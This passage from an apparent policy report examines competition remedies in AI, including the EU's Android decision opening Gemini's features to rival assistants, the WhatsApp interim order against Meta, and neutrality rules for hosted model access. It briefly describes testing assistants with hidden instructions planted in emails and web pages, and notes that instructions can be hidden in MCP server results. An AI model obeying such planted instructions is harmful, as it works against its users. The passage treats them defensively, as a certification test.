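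Because all assistants share this weakness, a fairer test would compare rivals with Gemini. A certifier could plant 1,000 hidden instructions in emails and web pages and count how many each assistant follows. If Gemini followed 12, a rival that followed 15 should pass, since the difference could easily be chance, but one that followed 60 should fail. A fixed limit on the number followed would stop a poor result by Gemini from lowering the standard for everyone. The certifier should also publish Gemini's score, which would make it hard for Google to demand more of its competitors than it achieves itself.

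Suspension needs a similar check. Google sees attacks first, so it should be able to cut off a dangerous assistant at once. Access could then return automatically unless an independent body confirmed the suspension within three days. Without that limit, a false alarm during a rival's launch could do the rival lasting damage. Certification could also cover the ambient features, at least for apps that listen or watch while the user is doing something else.

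### Whether rivals will use the access

Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), a commentary by a long-standing critic of the DMA, predicts that most likely no major assistant will use the new features, because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. The precedent is the system Apple built to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU. Nobody has released such an engine.

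The comparison is a useful warning, but assistants may have more to gain. If a special European version cost a developer $20 million a year and each extra customer brought in a margin of $100, the developer would need 200,000 extra customers to cover the cost, a little over 1% of the base-case entrant's 15 million. A start-up with 100,000 users could not expect to gain that many, so the largest rivals could gain most from the decision. An authority can reduce this cost by requiring stable connections that work the same way on every manufacturer's phone.

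Daring Fireball also suggests that Google could withdraw Gemini's deep integration from European phones. This would put Gemini and its rivals on equal terms, but users would lose useful functions. It is unclear whether the decision allows this, and removing functions people already use would be unpopular. Google could more easily delay new ones. It can comply with the duty to release them to rivals at the same time as Gemini by launching them late in Europe for everybody. An authority should therefore track how long Europeans wait for features available elsewhere, and count the delay as a drawback of the remedy.

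The delay also favours Google. The draft would have opened the features early in 2027, but under the final dates Gemini keeps its advantage for just over a year after the decision. A rival that applies for certification on the first possible day will have its answer by the end of May, leaving about two months to finish testing before August.

Google appealed the decision to the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*), arguing that Android is already open to other services. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise. The decision carries no fine because it is not a finding that Google broke the law, but the Commission can fine Google if it fails to comply.

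### WhatsApp and the price that worked as a refusal

Companies such as airlines and shops use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their computers to the app and exchange messages with customers. AI developers also used it to let people chat with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity or smaller assistants, such as the Spanish company Luzia's, as if they were contacts. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to ban companies whose main product is a general-purpose assistant. According to PPC Land (2026), the ban applied to newcomers at once and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. Other businesses could still use AI to serve customers, so an airline could use it to answer questions about luggage. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available in WhatsApp.

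Competition authorities reacted quickly by their usual standards. Italy's authority opened urgent proceedings in November, and Brazil's suspended the policy in Brazil in January. The Commission opened an antitrust case in December and formally objected in February. On 4 March Meta let the assistants back in for a fee, but the Commission concluded in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta offered a month's free access in May.

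On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the order is temporary and lasts while the investigation continues. To issue such an order, the Commission must show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It had done this only once before under its current procedural rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the competition commissioner, Ribera (2026), said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" and that the order would end by June 2029 at the latest.

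A fee can shut out a rival without a ban, as the base-case entrant shows. Suppose a customer exchanges 20 messages a day, or 7,300 a year, with the assistant through WhatsApp, and Meta charges the assistant's developer for every reply. The fees in the table are invented.

| Fee per reply | Yearly fee per customer | Entrant's margin per customer | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | 15% |
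| Half a cent | $36.50 | $63.50 | 24% |
| 1 cent | $73 | $27 | 56% |
| 5 cents | $365 | A loss of $265 | None |

A fee of about 1.4 cents per message would eliminate the whole margin. The fee might be reasonable for an airline that sends a passenger three messages a year, but an assistant is vulnerable to per-message charges because conversation is its entire product. Meta AI could pay the same fee without harm because the money would stay within Meta, so an authority should apply the same margin test as for cloud prices.

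In *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Chan (2026) quotes Meta's objection that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This is a fair objection to a permanent rule, since carrying billions of messages costs money and a free service invites overuse. A temporary price of zero has the advantage that Meta itself had chosen it, so the Commission did not have to calculate another one in a hurry. A final remedy could allow a charge based on the cost of carrying the messages, with the margin test as an upper limit.

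The Commission has since published its full reasoning. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

Meta said it would appeal. The law firm Steptoe points to a precedent that could help Meta. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales. The EU court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal case, and the Commission eventually withdrew them. After the five days had passed, Steptoe also noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access.

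The order's legal basis limits its use elsewhere. Steptoe explains that a company that has never opened its product generally has to do so only if rivals cannot compete without it, whereas the test is easier to meet when a company withdraws access it once gave. This helps authorities act against Meta, but it could discourage other companies from ever opening their products. The DMA avoids that problem for operating systems because its duty applies whatever the gatekeeper did before. Meta is also a gatekeeper, but the Act's messaging rules cover connections with rival messaging services and do not yet cover assistants. Legislators who wanted a lasting version of the WhatsApp remedy would need to add a duty that does.

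Rivals with API access are also still at a disadvantage to Meta AI, because Meta can place its assistant inside WhatsApp's own screens, while users have to find a rival and add it as a contact. Even so, being available in an app that people already open every day may help a small assistant more than a better model would.

### What voluntary standards can replace

Developers have been building common connections between assistants and other software without being ordered to. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later adopted. The owner of a service, such as a calendar, runs a small program called an MCP server. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list describing each action it can perform and the information that action requires. The model picks an action and fills in the details,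 for example "create event" with a date and a title, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol does something similar for AI agents that pass work to one another.

A common protocol reduces the number of connections developers must write to link five assistants to 200 services from 1,000 to 205, because each assistant and each service needs only one. This helps entrants most, since a new assistant can immediately use every service that already has a server. An authority can also refer to the protocol in an order instead of inventing its own technical format.

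A protocol such as MCP cannot oblige anyone to offer a connection. WhatsApp's API was documented and worked well, but Meta shut rivals out by changing a contract. Amazon sued in November 2025 to stop Perplexity's browser assistant from shopping on its site for users. The owner of an MCP server can refuse a rival assistant, charge it a high fee or offer it fewer functions than the owner's assistant gets. MCP also does not give an assistant a wake phrase, a view of the screen or permission to run in the background, all of which depend on the phone's operating system.

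Common standards therefore replace much of the technical work in an interoperability order but little of the legal duty. A practical order would let a gatekeeper comply through an open standard if rivals get the same functions, speed and price as its own assistant. It would also require the gatekeeper to keep the old connection running for a fixed period when the standard changes. The certification tests should also cover these connections, because an attacker can hide instructions in an MCP server's descriptions or results.

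### What rivals receive

The WhatsApp order and most of the Android decision easily pass the diffusion test. A rival uses its own model, usually on its own servers or rented cloud servers, and Gemini's weights stay with Google. An authority can also withdraw the access later, though this would inconvenience users who depend on the assistant.

An assistant that can read the screen can read answers from Gemini or ChatGPT when they appear there, which gives its developer an indirect route to another company's model. If a million users each displayed three such answers a day, the developer could collect 3 million exchanges a day, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign at its peak. Like exported chat archives, these would be poor training material, and collecting them secretly would break privacy law, but the order should still ban using screen contents to train general-purpose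 models. The ban has to appear in the terms for every app, because apps don't need a certificate to access ambient data.

Deep access also lets whatever model a rival uses act in people's accounts, without making the model more capable. That includes open-weight models whose safeguards somebody has removed. The security tests and Google's power to suspend assistants address this danger.

The only feature that involves sharing models is access to the small ones already on the phone. The most important is Gemini Nano, which can summarise or correct text without an internet connection. Google already let other apps use it, but the decision guarantees them the same performance as Google's own services. A rival's app sends a request to the operating system and receives an answer, so this is hosted access with the user's phone as the host, and nobody receives a new copy of the weights. A technically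 skilled phone owner may be able to extract the weights, but could try that without the decision.

The small size of these models limits the capabilities that could spread through them. Droid Life reports that Google's most advanced phone features, called Gemini Intelligence, require a recent version of Nano, a flagship chip and at least 12 gigabytes of memory. A model that used half of that memory and stored each weight in half a byte could have 12 billion weights, about 1% of the trillion in the earlier weight theft example. Anyone can already download open-weight models of that size, including Google's Gemma family. The memory requirement also reduces the benefit for competition at first, because many people own cheaper phones that don't meet it.

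Google can monitor models in its data centres for signs of distillation, but not models on people's phones. A phone that produces 20 tokens a second could write a 500-token answer every 25 seconds, or about 3,450 a day, so a thousand phones could match Alibaba's peak volume. Today such a small model is a poor teacher, and its answers would be worth little. They could become more useful as developers distil more ability into small models, because the duty to share new functions would extend to each improved version.

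An authority copying this remedy should therefore give rivals the right to use the model but not to obtain a copy. It should be cautious about letting them adapt the model, since further training can remove safeguards. Wolters Kluwer lists adaptation as part of the feature in the Commission's draft. A public body could compare each new version with the best open-weight models of similar size, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. If the phone's model had a dangerous ability that those models lacked, the equal-access duty would not take effect until those models had it too.

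Rivals can avoid depending on Google's model by using the feature that lets them install their own under the same conditions. This also protects them if Google keeps its next small model inside the Gemini app and argues that it is not part of Android. However, three assistants that each kept a 2-gigabyte model ready would take up half the memory of a 12-gigabyte phone. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, warned that the draft's rules on phone resources could make phones worse for their users. The decision allows apps to share an installed model, which would help if developers agreed on one. Otherwise the phone has to unload models that the user has not used recently, and Google should have to apply the same rule to Gemini Nano.

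## Equal terms for businesses that buy access to hosted models

Unlike the rival assistants on Android and WhatsApp, most application companies have no models of their own. They pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for hosted access, and that developer often sells a competing application. A neutrality rule would bar the developer from cutting these customers off or giving them worse terms. The rule is a borderline case among the alternatives to weight sharing because it requires the developer to provide access to a frontier model but not to share its weights.

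### Two coding tools and their suppliers

Windsurf makes a tool that uses AI models to write and edit software. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. A month later Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice (DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*). According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf had also lacked direct access to the newer Claude 4 at launch, though competing tools seemed to have it. Windsurf's users could still reach Claude through their own Anthropic accounts, and the company looked for other hosts of the model.

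Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also cited a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, answered that the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity (*Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*). Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) notes that Windsurf was still independent, as far as was publicly known. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Mohan, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

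*AI Neutrality*, a January 2026 proposal by Ramzanali and Rajan from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, uses the episode as its main case study. It stresses that Anthropic sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, and so gained when Windsurf's users left. Outsiders cannot tell how far Anthropic acted to win those users and how far it acted because it was short of accelerators. The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Windsurf had to bear so much of it.

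Cursor, a larger coding tool, had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would withhold its next model, Astra. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, according to the Forbes report that OpenAI cited. IDC (2026), a market research firm, said the withdrawal would also affect competition by removing a leading alternative to OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

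OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice of the cutoff, the most its contract allowed, and then extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra. The agreement also contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

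### What a neutrality rule would require

Ramzanali and Rajan's sample statute would cover companies of any size that offer a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) to customers in the United States, along with the companies' owners. It defines foundation models so loosely that the term includes any component that uses statistics or machine learning to turn inputs into outputs, such as an email spam filter. An authority should limit the rule to general-purpose models.

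The statute prohibits unjust or unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers. It covers prices, discounts and free trials, and also speed, reliability, limits on how many requests a customer may send, and access to new versions. A developer could still sell a faster service at a higher price if the tiers did not themselves discriminate unreasonably. It could not:

- favour companies it has invested in when computing power is scarce
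- tie the model to an unrelated product
- charge customers for switching or for using several models
- use confidential information about a customer's application to compete with it.

OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which makes a legal assistant. Under an equal-terms rule, OpenAI would have to offer other makers of legal assistants terms comparable to Harvey's. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

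The statute would permit developers to refuse service on only a few grounds, and distillation is not one of them. A developer need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls, or companies on US sanctions, export-control and national security lists. The statute would not stop developers from complying with other laws. The proposal is also meant to include an exception for fraud, crime and security threats, but the sample text is badly worded. Read literally, the clause means that developers have no obligation to protect against malicious activity, not that they may refuse a malicious customer.

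Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to antitrust cases, which would deal with one developer at a time. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the wider argument in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, written for the Brookings Institution. Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules for internet providers in 2015. He and Ramzanali accept that model developers may build applications, and object only when developers use control of the model to hold back competitors. They argue that internet providers, Amazon and Google did something similar in their own markets. They think the principles of the EU's Digital Markets Act fit the problem, but note that the European Commission recently decided against extending the Act to generative AI services.

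### The developer's own application

As with cloud services, a neutrality rule has to compare customers' terms with the terms the developer gives its own applications. The proposal's introduction includes the developer's own uses, but the sample statute refers to "customers" that the developer owns or operates. A product such as Claude Code is part of the developer, so it may not count as a customer.

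Suppose a developer sells its own coding tool for $240 a year. Serving a typical user's model requests for the year costs the developer $150, and outside companies pay $200 for the same requests. An independent tool that matches the price keeps $40 per customer, and the developer keeps $90. If each tool has fixed costs of $60 million, the independent needs 1.5 million customers to break even and the developer needs about 670,000. Every outside company pays the same $200, so comparing their prices would not reveal the developer's advantage.

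The margin test for cloud prices works here too. If the developer's tool has a million customers and had to pay $200 for each, it would have $40 million left, which would not cover its fixed costs. The developer could pass by cutting the outside price to $180, which would help its rivals, or by raising the price of its own tool to $260, which would make its customers pay for the remedy.

Speed and quality are harder to compare than price. A coding tool sends long requests and a chatbot sends short ones, so their waiting times differ even when the developer treats them equally. A developer could also answer some customers with a smaller model without telling them. An auditor could send the same programming problems through the developer's own coding tool and an independent one, at random times, and compare the delays and the number of correct solutions. The auditor would have to send these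 requests from ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise the developer could recognise them and give them better service.

### Application makers and model builders

The rule would help many companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine out of ten start-ups in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme, had built their businesses around AI, and that nearly all depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Investors have less reason to fund such a company if its supplier can withdraw within a week.

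Suppliers can offer every buyer equal terms and still charge high prices. *The Power of Defaults* (Palazzolo) describes Cursor and similar companies as suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady. Cursor was also in trouble before OpenAI's decision. In March 2026, *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI threatened Cursor's growth while it could still buy models from both. A neutrality rule would not protect a company from a competitor's better product.

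Equal terms would do even less for a firm that wants to build its own frontier model. The firm would receive answers to its requests, but no weights, training methods or accelerators. The base-case entrant would still need 15% of the market to break even.

An application company can develop its own model indirectly, by using a rented model to attract customers and then training its own with what it learns from them. Cursor worked with SpaceX's AI division on Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026. A neutrality rule would make the first stage safer, but few application companies have a partner with SpaceX's resources.

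### More answers for distillation

An equal-terms rule easily meets part of the requirement that a remedy not spread model capabilities, because the weights stay with their current hosts and a developer can stop serving a customer when the law allows it. Capabilities could still spread through distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the hosted model's outputs.

A large application receives a model's answers as part of its normal business. If a coding tool has a million users who each send 20 requests a day, its owner handles 20 million exchanges a day. In under eight days, that adds up to more exchanges than Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's entire campaign. The owner needs no fraudulent accounts, and the answers are solutions to real programming problems, which are better training material than everyday chat.

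Most of this exposure would exist without a neutrality rule, because developers already sell access to thousands of applications. The rule adds customers that a developer would otherwise turn away, including tools owned by rival model developers, which have the strongest reason to distil its model.

A strict reading of equal treatment could also remove existing protections. For instance, a rival that sees only summaries of a model's reasoning could claim that it gets a lower-quality service than the developer's own engineers, who see all of it. The rule should let a developer withhold the full reasoning from every outside customer.

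An equal-terms rule should also expressly allow a contract term that forbids training other models on the hosted model's answers, provided the developer applies it to every customer, including companies it has invested in. Otherwise a rival developer could argue that the term discriminates, since it affects only firms that train models. The term makes it harder for smaller developers to catch up, but without it, a developer with a duty to serve rivals would also have to let them train on its model's answers.

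### Safeguards and their misuse

A developer needs practical ways to enforce such terms, and each of them could also serve to harm a competitor.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a developer could misuse it | Limit on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Bulk collection of answers | Set the ceiling just below what a growing rival needs | Limits per end user, the same for every application |
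| Identity and ownership checks | Sales to hidden distillers or companies under sanctions | Keep asking for more documents | A fixed list of documents and a decision within ten days |
| Suspension for misuse | Attacks or distillation in progress | Make a vague accusation that the rival cannot answer | Reasons within two days, an independent ruling within ten |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Spread of cyber or biological abilities | Delay rivals while its own application uses the model | The same release date for its own general-purpose application |

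Limits per end user require the application to attach an anonymous identifier to each request. These identifiers would show the developer how many customers its rival has and how active they are, so the team that looks for misuse must not share this information with the team that sells the competing product. Usage limits also cannot prevent an application company from training a model on its own stored conversations. If the company belongs to a model developer, the authority could require it to store the hosted model's answers separately and have its training data audited every year, as the Commission's search data decision requires of recipients.

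Human review matters because automatic detection is unreliable when misuse is rare. Suppose 20 of a developer's 10,000 business customers are distilling its model. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 18 distillers and about 100 innocent companies. If the developer suspended them all, about 85% of the suspensions would be mistakes. The developer should be able to stop an attack immediately, but when it only suspects distillation, it could cap the customer at its usual volume until a person has checked the evidence.

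The developer should also act as narrowly as it can. In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor without cutting Cursor off. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position because Anthropic blocked its customer's customer. But blocking one user does less damage than suspending the whole application, so rules should favor it where there is evidence of misuse. Any suspension would also have to apply on every cloud that hosts the model, or the distiller would buy the same answers from another cloud.

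Under these conditions, Anthropic would have had to continue serving Windsurf, because its public reasons for restricting the coding tool did not include misuse. It could have reduced Windsurf's capacity only in line with that of similar customers. OpenAI had a better case against Cursor, another coding tool, because Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also owned a company that had broken OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could have demanded separate storage and audits, and refused service if SpaceX would not accept them. The December agreement suggests that two hostile companies can agree on terms broadly like these.

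### Would developers invest less?

A developer that has to give competitors access to each new model on the release date loses the head start for its own applications. It may then spend less on training, or keep its best models for its own products. The sample statute would not stop it from closing its API altogether, since the duty applies only to companies that offer a model to others.

The loss is probably modest for a developer that already depends on outside sales. Anthropic relies heavily on sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, so withdrawing from that business would be very costly. The rule also sets no maximum price, so the developer can recover its training costs from outside customers. A margin test is more restrictive because it limits how cheaply the developer can sell its own application. No developer has operated under such a rule, so the size of these effects is unknown.

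### Can customers simply switch?

The best-supported objection is that application companies can choose among several good models. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of the tool's user traffic. Truell had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Financial Times reporting cited in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, also supports this objection.

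A choice of models also weakens the developer's incentive to foreclose. In the coding example, the developer earns $50 a year on each customer of the independent tool and $90 on each customer of its own. Cutting off a tool with a million customers would cost it $50 million a year, so it would gain only if more than 556,000 of them moved to its own tool. If the independent tool offers four other models, most customers will probably stay and switch to one of those.

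Market shares can support either side. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had half at the end of 2023, so customers do switch providers. But Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader can exploit its position for some months and a short lead can become a lasting one.

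Switching models is also harder for small companies than for Cursor. A company whose tool relies on one model has to rewrite the tool's instructions and repeat its tests before using another. Letting users connect their own accounts replaces only part of the service. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access that Cursor itself arranges.

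A lighter rule could therefore apply to all developers, and the full duty only to those with, say, at least a quarter of spending on model access. On the 2025 figures, the full duty would cover Anthropic and OpenAI, and the authority would have to check the shares every year. The lighter rule would require developers to give 90 days' notice before ending or sharply reducing service, except for misuse or legal reasons. Europe's cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider drops (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). With 90 days' notice, a company in Windsurf's position could test another model and move its users before losing access to the old one.

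## Combining remedies and checking that they work

Notice periods and equal prices help companies that rent another company's model. A developer with its own model may lack both accelerators and customers, so an authority has to decide which shortage to ease first and whether easing one is enough.

### A package for the base-case entrant

In the earlier example, the base-case entrant needed 15% of users to break even but could reach only 10%. Suppose accelerator time for training and research makes up 60% of its $1.5 billion in fixed costs. A cloud access rule that cuts the price of that time by 30% would save $270 million a year and lower the break-even share to 12.3%, which is still more than the entrant can reach. An interoperability order that doubles its reach to 20% would make entry profitable without any help on computing costs.

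| Remedy | Fixed cost | Margin per customer | Break-even share | Reachable share | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $100 | 15% | 10% | Loss of $500 million |
| Training 30% cheaper | $1.23 billion | $100 | 12.3% | 10% | Loss of $230 million |
| Interoperability | $1.5 billion | $100 | 15% | 20% | Profit of $500 million |
| Interoperability and cheaper training | $1.23 billion | $100 | 12.3% | 20% | Profit of $770 million |
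| Training and serving 30% cheaper | $1.23 billion | $142 | 8.7% | 10% | Profit of $190 million |
| Interoperability, cheaper training and cheaper serving | $1.23 billion | $142 | 8.7% | 20% | Profit of $1.61 billion |

In the last two rows, the discount also covers the accelerators that answer requests. The entrant spends $140 a year per customer on these machines, so the discount adds $42 to its margin on each customer. Entry is then profitable even at 10% reach. A discount on training alone would have to reach 56% to bring the break-even share down to 10%. An authority drafting an access rule should therefore make sure that the rule covers inference. The benefit would shrink if every developer got the same discount and competition led them to pass it on to customers. If customer prices fell by the full $42, the break-even share would go back to 12.3%.

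Computing power also matters more when customers are easier to reach. This may be true for a developer that sells mainly to businesses, because businesses compare suppliers before they buy. If no accelerators are for sale, the entrant has no product to distribute.

### What earlier remedies achieved

The table's boldest assumption is that an order can double an entrant's reach. The best evidence on this comes from choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser or search engine instead of accepting the default.

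Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (*Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, 2025) compared Google's share of mobile search before and after interventions in the European Economic Area, Russia and Turkey with its share in countries that did not intervene. Vasquez Duque (*The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, 2025) used web traffic from other high-income countries to estimate what would have happened in the EU without the DMA's choice screens, and did the same for the browser screen that Microsoft had to show from 2010. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, 2026) compared daily Firefox users in 27 EU countries and 43 others, using data from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and employs two of them. Nordqvist (*Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find*, 2026) reports their revised figures from November. Allcott, Castillo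 and colleagues (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026) describe the experiment with Bing, which involved 2,354 American desktop users.

| Remedy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's browser choice screen in Europe, 2010 | Internet Explorer lost 2.1 percentage points in a year |
| Search choice screen on new Android phones, European Economic Area | Google lost less than 1 point |
| Search choice screen for all Android users, Russia | Google lost more than 10 points |
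| Ban on contracts that made Google the default, Turkey | Google lost more than 10 points |
| DMA choice screens, from March 2024 | Google Search lost 0.6 points and Chrome 1.8 |
| DMA browser choice screens, Firefox only | Use rose 91% on Apple devices and 13% on Android |
| Required choice of search engine, US experiment | 1.2% of Google's users picked Bing |

The large Firefox figure and the small Chrome figure are compatible. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple's mobile devices across the EU from 2022 to 2025, so nearly doubling its use there adds well under a million daily users. Vasquez Duque put Firefox's gain in the whole browser market at less than half a percentage point.

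According to PPC Land (2026), a June 2026 paper on the DMA by Jan Blockx, a law professor at the University of Antwerp, cited a much larger estimate of 6 million additional Firefox users. The paper is a legal analysis, and its evidence on Firefox comes from the study by Akesson and colleagues. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* gives 6 million as the number of times somebody picked Firefox on a choice screen. This differs from the number of additional users, since a person can pick Firefox and later go back to Chrome.

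The effect of a choice screen appears to depend heavily on who sees it. Apple showed the screen to existing users as well as new ones, while Android phones mostly showed it during the set-up of a new device. Decarolis and colleagues (2023) estimated in an earlier version of their study that Google would have lost about 3 points if every Android phone in the European Economic Area had shown the screen. The same issue is now in dispute in the UK. *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the CMA is due to decide on Google's screen by the end of 2026. DuckDuckGo has an interest in more people seeing the screen, but the Firefox results support its complaint.

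A good rival also has to be available. Russians could choose Yandex, a well-known local search engine. In Turkey, the competition authority banned both contract terms and payments that made Google the default, and Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones. Europe also let manufacturers license Android's app store without Google's search engine, but Google could still pay them to install it. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that these payments explain why the change had no visible effect.

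Trying a rival product changes more people's minds than being asked to choose one. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users $10 to use Bing for two days and then left them alone. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing, some because they preferred it and others because they forgot to switch back. The researchers used these results to estimate the effect of making Bing the default on every browser. Bing's market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the average consumer would be $73 a year worse off because many people would be stuck with a search engine they disliked. If browsers instead started with Bing and later asked users to choose, Google's share would fall by 15 points and consumers would be about as well off as before.

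These results are discouraging for the base-case entrant. A remedy that moved 1.2% of users would raise its reach from 10% to 11.2%, which is too little even with cheaper training. A delayed choice screen that moved 15% might do better, but if five rivals split those users equally, the entrant would gain 3 points. It could then reach 13% of the market, which is enough to survive only with cheaper training. Assistants may be easier to switch than search engines because fewer people have settled habits, but nobody has measured this.

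There is less evidence on interoperability. The DMA's messaging duty had applied for 20 months before WhatsApp connected to its first two outside services, both small. PPC Land also reports that Blockx found the duty to make phone data portable had so far produced one tool, which moves a phone number between an iPhone and an Android device. Google removed links to its own maps from European search results, but this did little for other map services. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, attributes this to habit and to the lack of good alternatives on the web. These cases suggest that an authority should find out which companies are ready to use a new connection before ordering anyone to build it.

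### Which remedies help each other

Cheaper computing and wider distribution reinforce each other. In the table, the discount on serving customers is worth $420 million a year to an entrant with 10 million customers and $840 million to one with 20 million.

Search data also has little effect without distribution. Allcott and colleagues expect Google's data to raise Bing's market share only slightly, partly because it would increase Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

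Several remedies partly replace each other:

- A developer that can change cloud provider within a month needs less protection against high prices, although it still needs an allocation rule during a shortage, when no other provider has machines to offer.
- Structural separation removes the need to audit how a cloud company treats its own AI division, though not the need to check how it treats different customers.
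- Access to Android and access to WhatsApp may bring an entrant many of the same people. If each would add 8 million users and half of them overlap, the two together add 12 million.

Remedies can also work against each other. Blockx argues that if apps and devices work perfectly with Android and the iPhone, their makers have less reason to support a new operating system. The concern comes from a 1990 paper by Laffont and Tirole on regulated networks. Likewise, if a company has a permanent right to rent the best hosted model on good terms, investors have less reason to fund a new one. An authority that wants more model developers could give access rights an end date, as the European Commission did with its five-year limit on search data.

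Separation can take away funding that a computing discount does not replace. If a ban on cloud companies' shareholdings cost the base-case entrant a $1 billion investment, the $270 million annual saving would take almost four years to make up the loss. A ban on discounts for committed spending can also bring back the double mark-up that fixed fees avoid.

Remedies written separately may conflict over security. For example, a duty to transfer data quickly conflicts with limits on outgoing traffic. The package of remedies should state that the security conditions take priority in any such conflict, and an independent body should decide whether a company is invoking them in good faith.

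Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, advise authorities to keep new obligations narrow and weigh their drawbacks, because intervention could reduce investment and experimentation. An authority combining remedies should therefore start with the one that eases the tightest bottleneck and add a second only if the entry calculation shows that the first will not be enough.

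### Timing and interim orders

Developers update their leading models every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Competition cases take much longer. The European Commission took 28 months from opening its case against Google to finding, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than rivals' in search results. The last column of the table assumes one model release every three months.

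| Case | What happened at the end of the period | Months since the case opened | Model releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp access, EU | Interim order took effect | 6 | 2 |
| Google search data, EU | Sharing due to start | 12 | 4 |
| Android features, EU | Features due to work | 18 | 6 |
| Google's ranking of its own services, EU | Commission found a breach | 28 | 9 |
| Cloud services, UK | CMA accepted voluntary changes | 30 | 10 |
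| Google search, US | Court ruled on remedies | 58 | 19 |

The effect on the market comes later still. In the April version of their study, Akesson and colleagues estimated that the choice screen had raised Firefox use on Apple devices by 12% in the first month, 59% in the tenth and 113% from the fifteenth month onwards (the long-run figure was revised to 91%). On Android there was no visible effect at first. Part of the later growth on Apple devices followed a redesign in December 2024, when Apple removed the "Not Now" button and began placing the chosen browser in the row of apps at the bottom of the screen. An authority that judged the remedy after three months would have missed most of its effect.

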